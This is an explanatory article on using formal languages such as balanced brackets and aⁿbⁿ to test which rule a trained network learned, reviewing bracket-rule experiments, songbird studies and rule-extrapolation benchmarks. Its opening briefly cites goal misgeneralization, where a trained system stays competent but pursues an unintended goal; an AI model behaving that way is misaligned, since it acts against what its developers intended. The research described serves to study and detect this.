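# Formal language tasks as tests of whether a network learned the intended rule

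## What a formal language task is and how a network can learn the wrong rule from it

A formal language is a set of strings with an exact definition, such as all balanced bracket strings. In a formal language task, an experimenter trains a neural network on examples from such a set and then tests it on strings that were not in the training data. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) reviews research of this kind dating back to at least 1989.

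Because the language is defined exactly, the experimenter knows the correct answer for every possible string. The experimenter can therefore train a network on data that fit two or more rules and then find out which one it learned. This matters for AI safety because of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct.

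### Strings, grammars and automata

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings, finite or infinite. A recognizer is a device that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The language it recognizes is the set of strings it accepts.

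The simplest recognizer of interest here is the finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and symbol. For example, the parity task is to determine whether the number of ones in a bit string is odd or even, and it needs only two states, "even" and "odd". The automaton starts in "even", changes state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts if it finishes in "odd". On 1101 it passes through odd, even, even and odd, so it accepts.

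A grammar defines a language by producing its strings. It consists of symbols that appear in the finished strings, auxiliary symbols that do not, a start symbol, and production rules for rewriting strings. Balanced brackets need only one auxiliary symbol, S, and two rules: replace S with (S)S, or replace S with nothing. Starting from S, applying the first rule twice and the second three times produces (()).

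The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars in 1956 by the form their production rules may take. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, match each level of the resulting hierarchy to the weakest kind of machine that can handle it:

| Level | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Current state only | Bit strings with an odd number of ones |
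| Context-free | Push-down automaton | Adds an unlimited stack, readable only at the top | Balanced brackets |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | Adds a bounded tape, readable anywhere | aⁿbⁿcⁿ: some number of a's, then as many b's, then as many c's |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | Adds an unlimited tape | Descriptions of programs that eventually halt |

Each level contains the ones above it in the table. No finite automaton can recognize balanced brackets, because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. With k states, two different numbers of opening brackets between 0 and k must leave the automaton in the same state, so it cannot determine how many closing brackets must follow. A machine with a stack can recognize balanced brackets by pushing a mark for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. This method fails on aⁿbⁿcⁿ because checking the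 b's against the a's empties the stack before the c's arrive.

The hierarchy ranks languages by how much memory an ideal machine needs to recognize them, which may have little to do with how easily a neural network learns them. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) raise this caution in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*. In their experiments, transformers did worst on the two regular languages, which are at the lowest level of the hierarchy.

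### Three formats and two families of network

An experimenter can turn a language into a training task in several ways. In recognition, the network reads a whole string and outputs a probability that it belongs to the language; a probability of at least one half counts as acceptance. In next-symbol prediction, the network reads the beginning of a string and either assigns a probability to each next symbol or marks which symbols could legally follow. In the language of balanced brackets, for example, either bracket can follow `(()`, but the string cannot end there. After `()`, the string can end or continue with an opening bracket, but a closing bracket is illegal. In transduction, the network turns one string into another, for example by reversing it.

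The choice of format affects what an experiment can establish. Recognition requires examples of strings outside the language, and there is no general method for choosing a sufficient finite set of them, so Delétang and colleagues used transduction instead. Butoi and colleagues object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies recognizers, so transduction results bear on a different and less well understood hierarchy. When they trained networks to recognize 18 languages, some rankings of the architectures were reversed. For example, the language Even Pairs contains the bit strings that switch between 0 and 1 an even number of times. Transformers had performed poorly on the transduction version, while recurrent networks had performed very well. On the recognition version, tested on strings of up to 500 symbols, transformers averaged 99% accuracy and two kinds of recurrent network averaged 60% and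 83%. The two studies also differed in details such as the number of layers, so format may not fully explain the reversal.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, after each symbol. It resembles an automaton, except that its state is continuous rather than discrete. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with an extra memory cell that can work as a set of counters.

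A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no running state of that kind. It converts each symbol into a vector that also encodes the symbol's position, then passes all the vectors through a fixed number of layers. Attention heads within the layers move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a score against each position in the string, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed versions of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the equations for these steps. In many transformers, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. For recognition, the network usually computes its answer from the final vector at the last position, which can contain information from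 the whole string.

### Why finite data never single out one language

If one language fits a finite set of labelled strings, infinitely many do. Changing whether that language includes a particular string outside the set produces a different language that fits the data equally well, and there are infinitely many such strings. Delétang and colleagues make the same point with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations.

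Rival rules give the same answers as the intended rule on all the training data. Most are contrived, such as "balanced brackets, except for one particular string of length 312", and nobody expects a network to learn them. The problem arises when a rival rule is at least as simple as the intended one, because the network may learn it instead. Which rule it learns then depends on its inductive bias, whose sources include the network's architecture, the training procedure and the distribution of initial weights.

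However, two different descriptions of a rule can define the same language. A bit string switches between 0 and 1 an even number of times exactly when its first and last symbols match, so "count the switches" and "compare the ends" always give the same answer. No test string can distinguish them, and we don't need to distinguish them to predict behaviour.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether unlimited data would remove the difficulty. In Gold's model, a learner receives an endless sequence of pieces of information and guesses the language after each one. A class of languages is learnable if a single guessing method, applied to any language in the class, eventually settles permanently on a correct guess. Gold compared two sources of information. A text lists every string in the language at least once, in any order, and no other strings. An informant lists all possible strings and labels each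 as in the language or not. Gold reports in the paper's abstract (reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) that the class of context-sensitive languages is learnable from an informant, but even the class of regular languages is not learnable from a text.

The negative half has a short proof, which Johnson (2004) gives in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* for any class that contains an infinite chain of ever larger languages and their union. The regular languages are one such class. Let Lₙ contain the strings of one to n a's, and let L∞ contain all non-empty strings of a's. Suppose a learner can learn all of these. We show it the string "a" repeatedly until it guesses L₁, as it must, because endless repetition of "a" is a text for L₁. Then we add "aa" until it guesses L₂, then "aaa" until it guesses L₃, and so on. The full presentation is a text for L∞, but the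 guesses never settle, so the learner fails on L∞. If the learner instead gets stuck at some stage and never guesses Lₙ, it fails on Lₙ.

Johnson mainly aims to correct misreadings of this theorem, and two of the corrections matter here. First, the theorem concerns classes of languages. Any single language, however complicated, is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. Second, the theorem also covers learners with built-in preferences. A preference for smaller languages, for example, changes which language in the class the learner gets wrong, but there is always at least one.

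A training set that correctly labels strings as inside or outside the language resembles Gold's informant more than a text. With an informant, Gold's theorem guarantees only that the learner's guesses are eventually right, so its guess at any given moment may still be wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) illustrate this in *Language Generation in the Limit* with two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner that has seen a million examples, all of even length, still cannot be sure which language is the right one, since the next example may have odd length.

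Their main theorem complicates judging a network by its output. They prove that, for any countable list of infinite candidate languages, an algorithm can eventually produce only new, valid strings from the unknown language, even when it can never identify that language. It may keep to a narrow part of the language. A program that prints only ()() and longer strings like it will never produce an unbalanced string, and its output is equally consistent with several different rules about brackets. The word "eventually" again makes this a weak guarantee. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) describes a class for which, over any fixed number of rounds, some language that fits all the examples makes all the generator's outputs wrong.

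### Two rules for brackets

The equal-count rule accepts a bracket string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no prefix (initial stretch of the string) has more closing than opening brackets. The strings that satisfy the nesting rule form the language Dyck-1.

| String | Opening | Closing | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
|() | 2 | 2 | accept | accept |
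| (()()) | 3 | 3 | accept | accept |
| (()( | 3 | 1 | reject | reject |
|)) | 1 | 3 | reject | reject |
|)(() | 3 | 3 | accept | reject |

A network that trains only on strings like the first four can reach a perfect score with either rule. The rules disagree on the last string, because its first three symbols contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. Of the 184,756 strings of length 20 with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, only 16,796 are properly nested, so the rules disagree on the other 167,960.

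Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a training set this way from a million strings, each satisfying both rules or neither. The 270 networks they trained did not all treat the withheld strings the same way. The labels in such a training set are all correct, but it has none for strings on which the rules give different answers, and more data of the same kind would not add any. Even Gold's guarantee of success in the limit does not apply, because it requires an informant that eventually labels every string.

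A third rule, which accepts a string if its counts are equal and it begins with an opening bracket, also fits all the training data. Every nested string begins that way, and every rejected string in the data has unequal counts. This rule accepts ())( as the equal-count rule does, but rejects )( as the nesting rule does. The strings in the test therefore determine which rules an experimenter can rule out.

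### What an exact definition buys

If a language is defined by a finite automaton, you can check whether a string belongs to it by following the automaton's transitions once through the string. Context-free languages need a parser, a program that determines whether a grammar could have produced the string. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of language models that use a parser to confirm that strings meant to be invalid really are. A string with random errors can be valid by accident, and without this check, a model that correctly judged it valid would be marked wrong.

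With natural data, such as the emails a spam filter receives, nobody can list the right answer for every possible input or write down every rule that fits the training set. It is also hard to say which inputs are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training data, and which are out-of-distribution, meaning that this distribution never or almost never produces them. Mészáros and colleagues write that in complex real-world data sets, "even defining what is out-of-distribution is ...". With a formal language, the experimenter wrote the program that generated the training strings and can work out what it never produces.

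The drawback of formal language tasks is that they are artificial. Butoi and colleagues note that transformers perform much better on natural language than on formal languages, and leave the reason as an open question. A network's score on bracket strings is therefore a poor guide to its general ability, even when the strings show clearly which rule it learned.

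## How to build a test that separates the intended rule from its rivals

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues follows a design that works for any formal language. The experimenter trains a network on strings where two rules agree and checks that it gets nearly all new strings of the same kind right. The experimenter then tests it on the distinguishing set, the strings on which the rules give different answers. In the example below, the nesting rule is the intended rule and the equal-count rule is the rival.

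### A worked example with strings of length 6

There are 64 bracket strings of length 6. Twenty of them have three opening and three closing brackets, and five of those are properly nested: `((()))`, `(()())`, `(())()`, `()(())` and `()()()`. The nesting rule and the equal-count rule both accept these five and reject the 44 strings with unequal counts, so these 49 strings can serve as training data. The remaining 15 strings are the distinguishing set. They have equal counts but are not properly nested, so the nesting rule rejects all of them.

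| What the model checks | Strings accepted, out of 15 | Score under the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 15 | 0% |
| First bracket opens | 5 | 67% |
| Last bracket closes | 5 | 67% |
| First bracket opens and last bracket closes | 1 | 93% |
| Nesting | 0 | 100% |
| Nothing (coin flips) | 7.5 on average | 50% on average |

Suppose the experimenter has listed only the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, and a network gets 10 of the 15 strings right. Neither rule produces that score, so the network either follows an unlisted rule or answers partly at random. Coin flips get 10 or more right about 15% of the time, so the experimenter needs to look at the individual answers to distinguish these explanations. If the network wrongly accepts exactly the five strings that begin with an opening bracket, chance is a poor explanation, because coin flips would produce that pattern only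 once in 32,768 attempts. The experimenter can then add "first bracket opens" to the list, under which the network scores 15 out of 15. Because the experimenter found this rule by looking at the answers, it needs to be confirmed on new strings.

If half the training strings are valid, checking only the first bracket gives 75% training accuracy. A network with near-perfect training accuracy must therefore use the bracket counts too, at least on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues still found trained networks that judged the distinguishing strings by their first bracket. These networks scored about 55%, the share of test strings that began with a closing bracket.

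High scores also need careful interpretation. A model that checks only the two ends of the string makes just one mistake in the example, on `())(()`. Longer strings expose the flaw better, and the model would score 81% on all the distinguishing strings of length 20.

A perfect score can also mislead because the right answer for every string in the distinguishing set is "reject". Every nested string has equal counts, so the two rules disagree only on strings that the equal-count rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. A network that rejected everything unfamiliar would therefore score 100%. To rule this out, the experimenter must also check that the network accepts nested strings it has not seen before. There are too few nested strings of length 6 for this check.

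### Running the test on real networks

Li and colleagues used strings of 2 to 40 brackets, all of even length so that a network could not identify invalid strings by their odd length. To make invalid training strings, they chose each bracket at random and discarded any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. To make the distinguishing set, they shuffled equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and discarded any string that was properly nested. They trained on 200,000 distinct strings, half of them valid, and showed each one five times, for a total of one million training examples. They held out 1,000 strings of the same kind for validation and tested on 1,000 distinguishing strings.

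All their networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the validation strings. Without that accuracy, mistakes on the distinguishing set might only mean that a network had not learned the task. For example, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that transformers failed to fit even their training data on parity. They take this as a sign that training could not find a solution, which is a different problem from learning the wrong rule.

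Chance is 50% for a yes-or-no answer, but the experimenter must calculate it when a network has to complete a string. Mészáros and colleagues define chance as the performance of a model that gives every possible next symbol the same probability. For one of their languages, such a model satisfies one rule 50% of the time and the other 33% of the time, so a score of 45% would be below chance on the first rule and above chance on the second. Even a perfect score doesn't always show that a network learned the rule. On another language, their simplest model appeared to obey the rule that b's come before a's, but only because the prompts already obeyed it and the model always ended the string immediately.

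### Songbirds and the recursive rule

Biologists had the same difficulties when they tested whether birds can learn grammars. In *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006) trained 11 starlings to distinguish two patterns of rattles (A) and warbles (B), ABAB and AABB. The second is the n = 2 case of aⁿbⁿ, a language that no finite automaton can recognize. Nine of the birds learned the task, after about 30,000 trials on average.

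The researchers tested four of these birds further. The birds correctly classified new sequences of the same sounds and longer ones such as AAABBB and AAAABBBB. To check whether the birds were using simpler rules, the researchers played strings that fitted neither pattern, such as AAAA, ABBA and AAAB. They concluded that the birds had learned aⁿbⁿ or something functionally equivalent, and that the ability to classify recursive patterns is not uniquely human.

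Van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, ran a similar experiment on eight zebra finches. Once the birds could distinguish AABB from ABAB, the researchers also tested them on entirely different types of sound in the same two orders. A bird should still succeed only if it had learned a rule about order rather than what particular sequences sound like. Seven of the eight failed and had to learn the task again.

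The eighth bird succeeded, so the researchers looked for the rule it was using. They had trained it to peck after AABB and to hold back after ABAB. Its average number of pecks per 30 presentations of each string was:

| String | Responses out of 30 | Fits aⁿbⁿ? | Ends in BB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 24.5 | yes | yes |
| ABAB | 1 | no | no |
| AAABBB | 20 | yes | yes |
| AAAABBBB | 21 | yes | yes |
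| BBBB | 23 | no | yes |
| AAAB | 8 | no | no |
| ABBA | 1.5 | no | no |

The string BBBB revealed this bird's rule. The longer strings could not, because every string of the form aⁿbⁿ with at least two B's ends in BB. Of the other three birds that heard these test strings, two best fitted the rule "contains AA" and one best fitted "begins with AA".

These results do not show that the starlings also used simple cues. Van Heijningen and colleagues call the starling evidence inconclusive, partly because the earlier study reported averages across birds. If each bird used a different simple rule, a test for any one of those rules would give a weak average result, and no simple rule would seem to explain the birds' behavior. Averages over networks can mislead in the same way. If five networks follow the equal-count rule and five follow the nesting rule, their average score on the distinguishing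 set is 50%, the same as random guessing, so it is important to score each network separately.

*Assessing the uniqueness of language*, a later review of the animal studies, sets two conditions for showing that an animal has learned an abstract rule. The animal must still distinguish the patterns when the sounds come from new categories, and it must correctly judge whether test strings fit the rule. The first condition is hard to apply to a network, which has no useful vector for a symbol it never saw in training.

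### Ways to move beyond the training data

Withholding the strings on which two rules disagree is one way to create a distinguishing set. An experimenter can also change some other property of the strings between training and testing. Each change suits particular rivals:

| Change | Example | Rival rule it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Longer strings | Train on lengths up to 40, test up to 500 | Any rule that is right only up to the training length |
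| Deeper nesting | Train with at most 3 brackets open at once, test with 10 | "Balanced, and never more than 3 brackets open" |
| Different symbol frequencies | Train parity on strings with at most 10 ones, test with 20 | A memorized answer for each number of ones up to 10 |
| A prompt that already breaks one rule | Train on aⁿbⁿ, then ask for a completion of "bba" | Any rule that stops matching the numbers of a's and b's once the order is wrong |

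Length is the most common property to vary, but also the least specific, because longer strings usually contain more ones and can have deeper nesting. If a network fails on longer strings, the length, the number of ones or the depth could be responsible. Changing the depth or the number of ones while keeping the length fixed makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.

With any of these changes, the experimenter also has to keep the new kind of string out of every stage of training, including validation. Experimenters commonly use validation scores to adjust the learning rate, decide when to stop and choose which network to keep. Butoi and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols, with validation strings of up to either 40 or 80 symbols. Only the shorter validation set tests how a network extends a rule without guidance from longer strings. The longer set helps to show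 whether the architecture can learn a solution at all. On parity, for strings of up to 500 symbols, LSTMs averaged 90% with the shorter set, while the best of 40 networks reached 100% with the longer set. Part of that gap comes from comparing an average with a best result.

### Negative examples that are too easy

Butoi and colleagues warn that when strings outside the language are made by choosing symbols at random, they often look so unlike valid strings that a network can reject them without learning the rule. One of their languages contains only repetitions of 01, such as 010101. A network that checked only the first ten symbols would accept fewer than one in a thousand random strings of length 40.

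About 12% of random invalid bracket strings of length 40 have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On a test made of half valid strings and half random invalid ones, a network that only checks for equal counts therefore scores about 94%. That score could be mistaken for near-mastery of nesting, even though the network misclassifies every string that distinguishes the equal-count rule from correct nesting.

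Butoi and colleagues made only half of their invalid strings at random. For the other half, they took a valid string and inserted, deleted or replaced symbols, usually only a few, then checked that the result was invalid. They examined their best transformers on two languages, the repetitions of 01 and a language with two types of bracket nested at most three deep. On both languages, the transformers had the most trouble with invalid strings that were one or two edits away from a valid one, even though they had seen many such strings in training.

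*MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages, tests separately how well networks handle longer strings and how well they distinguish similar ones. Each language has four test sets. The strings are either within the training lengths or longer, and they are either random or in pairs that differ by one edit, with one string in the language and the other outside it. Neural networks generally did worse on the paired strings than on the random ones.

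Hard negative examples may not separate the nesting rule from the equal-count rule. Inserting, deleting or replacing one bracket in a nested string always makes the counts unequal. The equal-count rule therefore rejects every invalid string that is one edit from a nested one, and it would score perfectly on a test built only from such pairs. Turning a nested string into an invalid string with equal counts takes at least two edits, as in changing `()` to `)(`.

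### Positions the network has never used

A transformer trained on strings of at most 40 symbols gets no training on position 41. It may fail on a longer string because the position is new, even if it learned the right rule. Altabaa and colleagues found that the method of encoding positions strongly affects whether transformers generalize to longer strings, and that different tasks need different methods.

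Nevermann and Gros (2026) separated the two explanations with a copying task in *Distance generalization in transformers*. They kept every input at 256 symbols, so that no position was new at test time, and varied the delay between a group of symbols and the point where the network had to repeat it. The transformers trained on delays of 15 to 25, and all of them did well within that range but lost accuracy at other delays. So unfamiliar positions cannot fully explain failures of this kind.

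Transformers without explicit position encoding generalized best in that experiment, and those with rotary encoding, the standard method in large language models, generalized worst. A transformer without explicit position encoding can still work out the order of symbols because each position draws only on itself and earlier ones.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes tests of transformers without position encodings. The models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and had to predict an automaton's states on strings of up to 500. The researchers also put a separator after each symbol and asked for the state only at the separators. Otherwise, each symbol would have lined up with the state to be predicted at its position, giving the models another clue about position.

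The bracket test avoids the problem more simply, because its distinguishing strings are no longer than its training strings. Results on longer strings are harder to interpret. The transformers that Butoi and colleagues trained used a fixed position encoding and scored poorly on many languages at lengths of up to 500. Unfamiliar positions may have contributed, but the networks' errors usually did not grow much with length, which suggests that positions were not the main cause.

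### Data properties that vary together

Changing one property of a data set often changes others. Removing duplicates, for example, can create a link between length and validity. There are only 42 nested strings of length 10, but 772 with unequal counts. If an experimenter fills both halves of a data set with distinct strings, the nested ones run out sooner at short lengths, so most short strings in the set are invalid. Length is too weak a clue to give near-perfect accuracy, but training can still teach the network to use it.

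Such links can also distort conclusions about how much data a network needs. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues demonstrate this in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* with probabilistic automata, which generate strings by choosing each transition with a fixed probability. Their first automaton combines an easy language with a hard one. If the first symbol is a, the string contains only a's (the language aa*). If the first symbol is b, the string has an odd number of b's (a version of parity). One probability determines how often the automaton takes each branch.

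Raising the probability of the parity branch gives the network more parity strings, but it also changes the average length of the training strings. If a network sees few parity strings and does badly on them, the cause might be the shortage of examples, the different lengths or the difficulty of parity itself.

To study the effect of frequency, researchers usually sample data from many versions of an automaton, count how often the feature of interest occurs in each data set, and compare the counts with the networks' performance. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared this method with one that sets the count directly. For a given automaton, they drew a data set in which the chosen transitions occurred exactly N times.

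The method replaces each probability in the automaton with a list of probabilities, one for each possible count of a chosen transition. This avoids drawing data sets until one happens to have the right count, which would usually take far too long. If a step uses the transition with probability 0.3, its list is (0.7, 0.3), for zero uses and one use. Two such steps in a row give (0.49, 0.42, 0.09), for zero, one and two uses. Combining the lists along all paths gives the probability of every count for a whole string. The sampler uses these probabilities to divide the N uses among the strings, then generates each string with its assigned count.

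The researchers measured how far each network's next-symbol probabilities were from the automaton's in each state. On the automaton that combines aa* with parity, the two sampling methods gave different learning curves. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformers' error in one of the parity states levelled off, while the LSTMs' error fell to about a tenth of that level.

In a second setting, ordinary sampling reversed the apparent effect of symbol frequency at low counts. The researchers generated 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, and set the symbol counts directly for 97 of them. With exact counts, error fell as a symbol became more frequent. With ordinary sampling, error rose with frequency up to around 250 occurrences, then fell. The automata that rarely produced the symbol were also easier to learn, so a low count appeared to help.

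The researchers trained each architecture at only one size, and they present the comparison between LSTMs and transformers as an illustration. The reversal is still a warning for anyone who varies the mix of training strings to see which rule a network learns. Exact counting also requires a formal language. The researchers note that in natural text, the features of interest would need approximate labels.

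## Counting, nesting and ordering: which rule networks follow when the rules conflict

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks on data that fit both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule. All the networks classified familiar kinds of string almost perfectly, but they differed on the 1,000 strings that distinguish the two rules. On these, 66 networks accepted every string, as the equal-count rule does, and only three rejected every string, as the nesting rule does. Most of the rest gave mixed answers, including 18 that followed a rule based on the first bracket alone.

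Another way to set two rules against each other is to ask a network to complete a string that already breaks one of them. Mészáros and colleagues tested five architectures this way on six languages, and none did best on all six.

### The 270 bracket networks

For a string of n brackets, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j. The two rules are then:

- **Equal-count rule:** accept if o(n) = c(n).
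- **Nesting rule:** accept if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The difference o(j) − c(j) is the depth at position j. Every distinguishing string ends at depth 0 but falls below 0 at an earlier position. For example, the depths in `())(()` are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. The equal-count rule depends only on the final depth, whereas the nesting rule depends on the depth at every position.

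The networks were small transformers with 53,000 to 153,000 parameters, one to three layers, and two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied weight decay, setting it to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps reinforcing it. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data.

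### Three clusters, with many networks in between

Li and colleagues scored the networks by the nesting rule, so a network that accepts all the distinguishing strings scores 0%. They plotted the networks with t-SNE, a method that places networks with similar answers close together. One cluster scored near 0%, another scored high, and a third scored about 55%. The networks in the third cluster gave nearly identical answers.

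| Layers | Networks | Accepted all 1,000 strings | Judged by the first bracket | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The researchers take the clusters as support for the view that a network either follows a rule completely or not at all. This view fits the one-layer networks well but the deeper ones less well, since 147 of the 180 deeper networks fall outside every column of the table. By the researchers' measure, only 53% of all the networks settled near either rule, meaning that their score reached 20% or less, or 80% or more, and stayed there for almost all the rest of training. t-SNE can also make groups look more separate than they are.

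Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same task. Every LSTM scored above 60%, so none learned the equal-count rule. The LSTMs had about 250,000 parameters, more than any of the transformers, but the transformer results don't suggest that size alone makes a network favour the nesting rule.

### The first-bracket networks

The 18 networks in the third cluster accepted a distinguishing string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. All of them had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks with that combination. On familiar strings, they also used the bracket counts.

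Li and colleagues suggest that a leftover circuit is responsible. On this hypothesis, the network learns early in training to check the first bracket, which helps because every training string that begins with a closing bracket is invalid. The network later learns to count and stops relying on the first bracket for familiar strings, but the old circuit still determines the network's output on unfamiliar ones.

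Two findings support this. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay ended up with the equal-count rule, as we would expect if weight decay removes circuits that no longer help with the training data. Many one-layer networks that ended up with that rule also seem to have gone through a first-bracket stage, when they scored about 55% on the distinguishing strings.

The evidence for that stage is incomplete, because the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved checkpoints per network. At those checkpoints, one-layer networks that scored between 54% and 56% almost always judged by the first bracket. Two- and three-layer networks sometimes had the same score during training, but their saved answers did not follow the first bracket. A score of 55% is therefore not enough to show that a network uses this heuristic. The researchers also did not locate the circuit.

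These 18 networks can also be described more simply as accepting a string if its counts are equal and it begins with an opening bracket. This single rule accounts for their answers on both familiar and distinguishing strings. It gives the same answer as "count on familiar strings, check the first bracket on unfamiliar ones" for every string of even length, because every such string is either of a kind seen in training or a distinguishing string.

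Strings of odd length, which never occurred in training, might distinguish the two descriptions. The combined rule rejects `(()` because its bracket counts are unequal, but a network that judges unfamiliar strings by their first bracket would accept it.

### Depth, weight decay and chance

No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks tended to follow it, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied most, and their largest group, 20 networks, scored below 10%. The tendency toward nesting therefore peaked at two layers instead of growing with depth. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

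Weight decay made networks with one or three layers more likely to follow the equal-count rule, and networks with two layers more likely to follow the nesting rule. With the stronger setting, all 30 two-layer networks rejected more than half of the distinguishing strings. If weight decay favoured the simpler rule, and the same rule were simpler for every network, it would push networks toward that rule at every depth. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule counts as simplest depends on the architecture.

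They varied only the amount of weight decay, but its timing may matter too. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports training transformers on a different task for 20,000 steps. Weight decay during the first 5,000 steps alone left out-of-distribution accuracy at chance, about 15%. The same amount during the next 5,000 steps raised it to 93%, similar to the 91% from weaker weight decay throughout training. These are averages over three seeds.

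In the bracket experiment, a network's score on the distinguishing strings depended heavily on chance. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, often moved the score by 10 percentage points or more, and the largest change was over 90 points. Neither change affected accuracy on familiar strings, so a researcher who trained one network and checked only its validation accuracy could not tell that another seed could produce a different rule.

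The rules also took different amounts of time to learn. Early in training, networks tended to reject the distinguishing strings, as the nesting rule requires, but this rarely lasted. They may have done so because the invalid training strings were much more varied than the valid ones. Networks could settle on the equal-count rule at about the time they mastered the training task. Those that settled on the nesting rule often did so long afterwards, so stopping training when validation accuracy levelled off would have missed some of them.

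### Completing a string that already breaks a rule

The language aⁿbⁿ has two rules. The ordering rule is that all a's come before all b's, and the counting rule is that there are as many a's as b's. The prompt `bbaab` breaks the ordering rule, and no completion can repair it. A network can still satisfy the counting rule by adding one a, which gives `bbaaba`. Rule extrapolation means continuing to obey one rule when the prompt breaks another.

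Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Position* and explained why training does not determine what a network will do. A language model's loss measures how much probability the model gives to the strings in the data. No string in aⁿbⁿ begins with `bbaab`, so the loss is the same however the model would continue that prompt.

To show this, the researchers trained three groups of transformers on aⁿbⁿ. The first group saw only strings from the language. The second also practised completing broken prompts so that the numbers of a's and b's were unequal, and the third practised completing them so that the numbers were equal. The researchers then tested all three groups on broken prompts of eight letters.

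| Extra practice on broken prompts | Loss on valid strings | Completions with equal counts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0215 | 44% | 34–63% |
| Unequal counts | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Equal counts | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The losses are nearly the same but the behaviour is very different, so we cannot tell from a model's loss on valid strings whether it will keep counting once the order is wrong. The 44% in the first row reflects the inductive bias of the transformer and its training, since nothing in the data rewarded equal counts on such prompts.

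### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues extended the test to six languages. In each, the prompt breaks one rule and leaves the other possible to satisfy.

| Language | Rule the prompt breaks | Rule it can still satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| b followed by any string with an even number of a's | Starts with b | Even number of a's |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | b's before a's | Even number of a's |
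| aⁿbⁿ | a's before b's | As many a's as b's |
| Nested brackets of two types | Round brackets pair and nest | Square brackets pair and nest |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | a's before b's before c's | Equal numbers of all three |
| Paired brackets of two types, which may cross, as in `([)]` | Round brackets pair | Square brackets pair |

They compared transformers and LSTMs with three other architectures: a linear model with no hidden layers; Mamba, which keeps a running state and updates it depending on the current symbol; and xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM with a larger memory. The next table gives the percentage of completions that satisfied the remaining rule, with the standard deviation across five seeds.

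| Language | Chance | Linear | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then an even number of a's | 50 | 50 ± 0 | 86 ± 14 | 59 ± 6 | 45 ± 46 | 68 ± 18 |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | 50 | 51 ± 5 | 100 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 7 ± 21 | 100 ± 0 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 15 | 28 ± 0 | 38 ± 21 | 30 ± 4 | 66 ± 16 | 44 ± 25 |
| Nested brackets | 13 | 0 ± 0 | 54 ± 28 | 64 ± 16 | 98 ± 9 | 69 ± 16 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.3 | 0 ± 0 | 7 ± 4 | 10 ± 1 | 19 ± 9 | 12 ± 6 |
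| Paired brackets | 13 | 0 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 68 ± 16 | 98 ± 5 | 77 ± 16 |

Networks that behave alike on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones, and the results for aⁿbⁿ show this most clearly. Every architecture except the linear model obeyed both rules perfectly on intact prompts, but on broken prompts these architectures' average scores for equal counts ranged from 30% to 66%.

The transformers' low scores on the first two languages have a different cause. Both languages require a network to track whether the number of a's is even, a form of parity, and the transformers scored below chance even on intact prompts. They had not learned this rule, so we can learn little from these results about what happens when another rule breaks. On the first language, scores also had a spread of 46 points, with some runs very high and others very low, so the average of 45% describes neither group.

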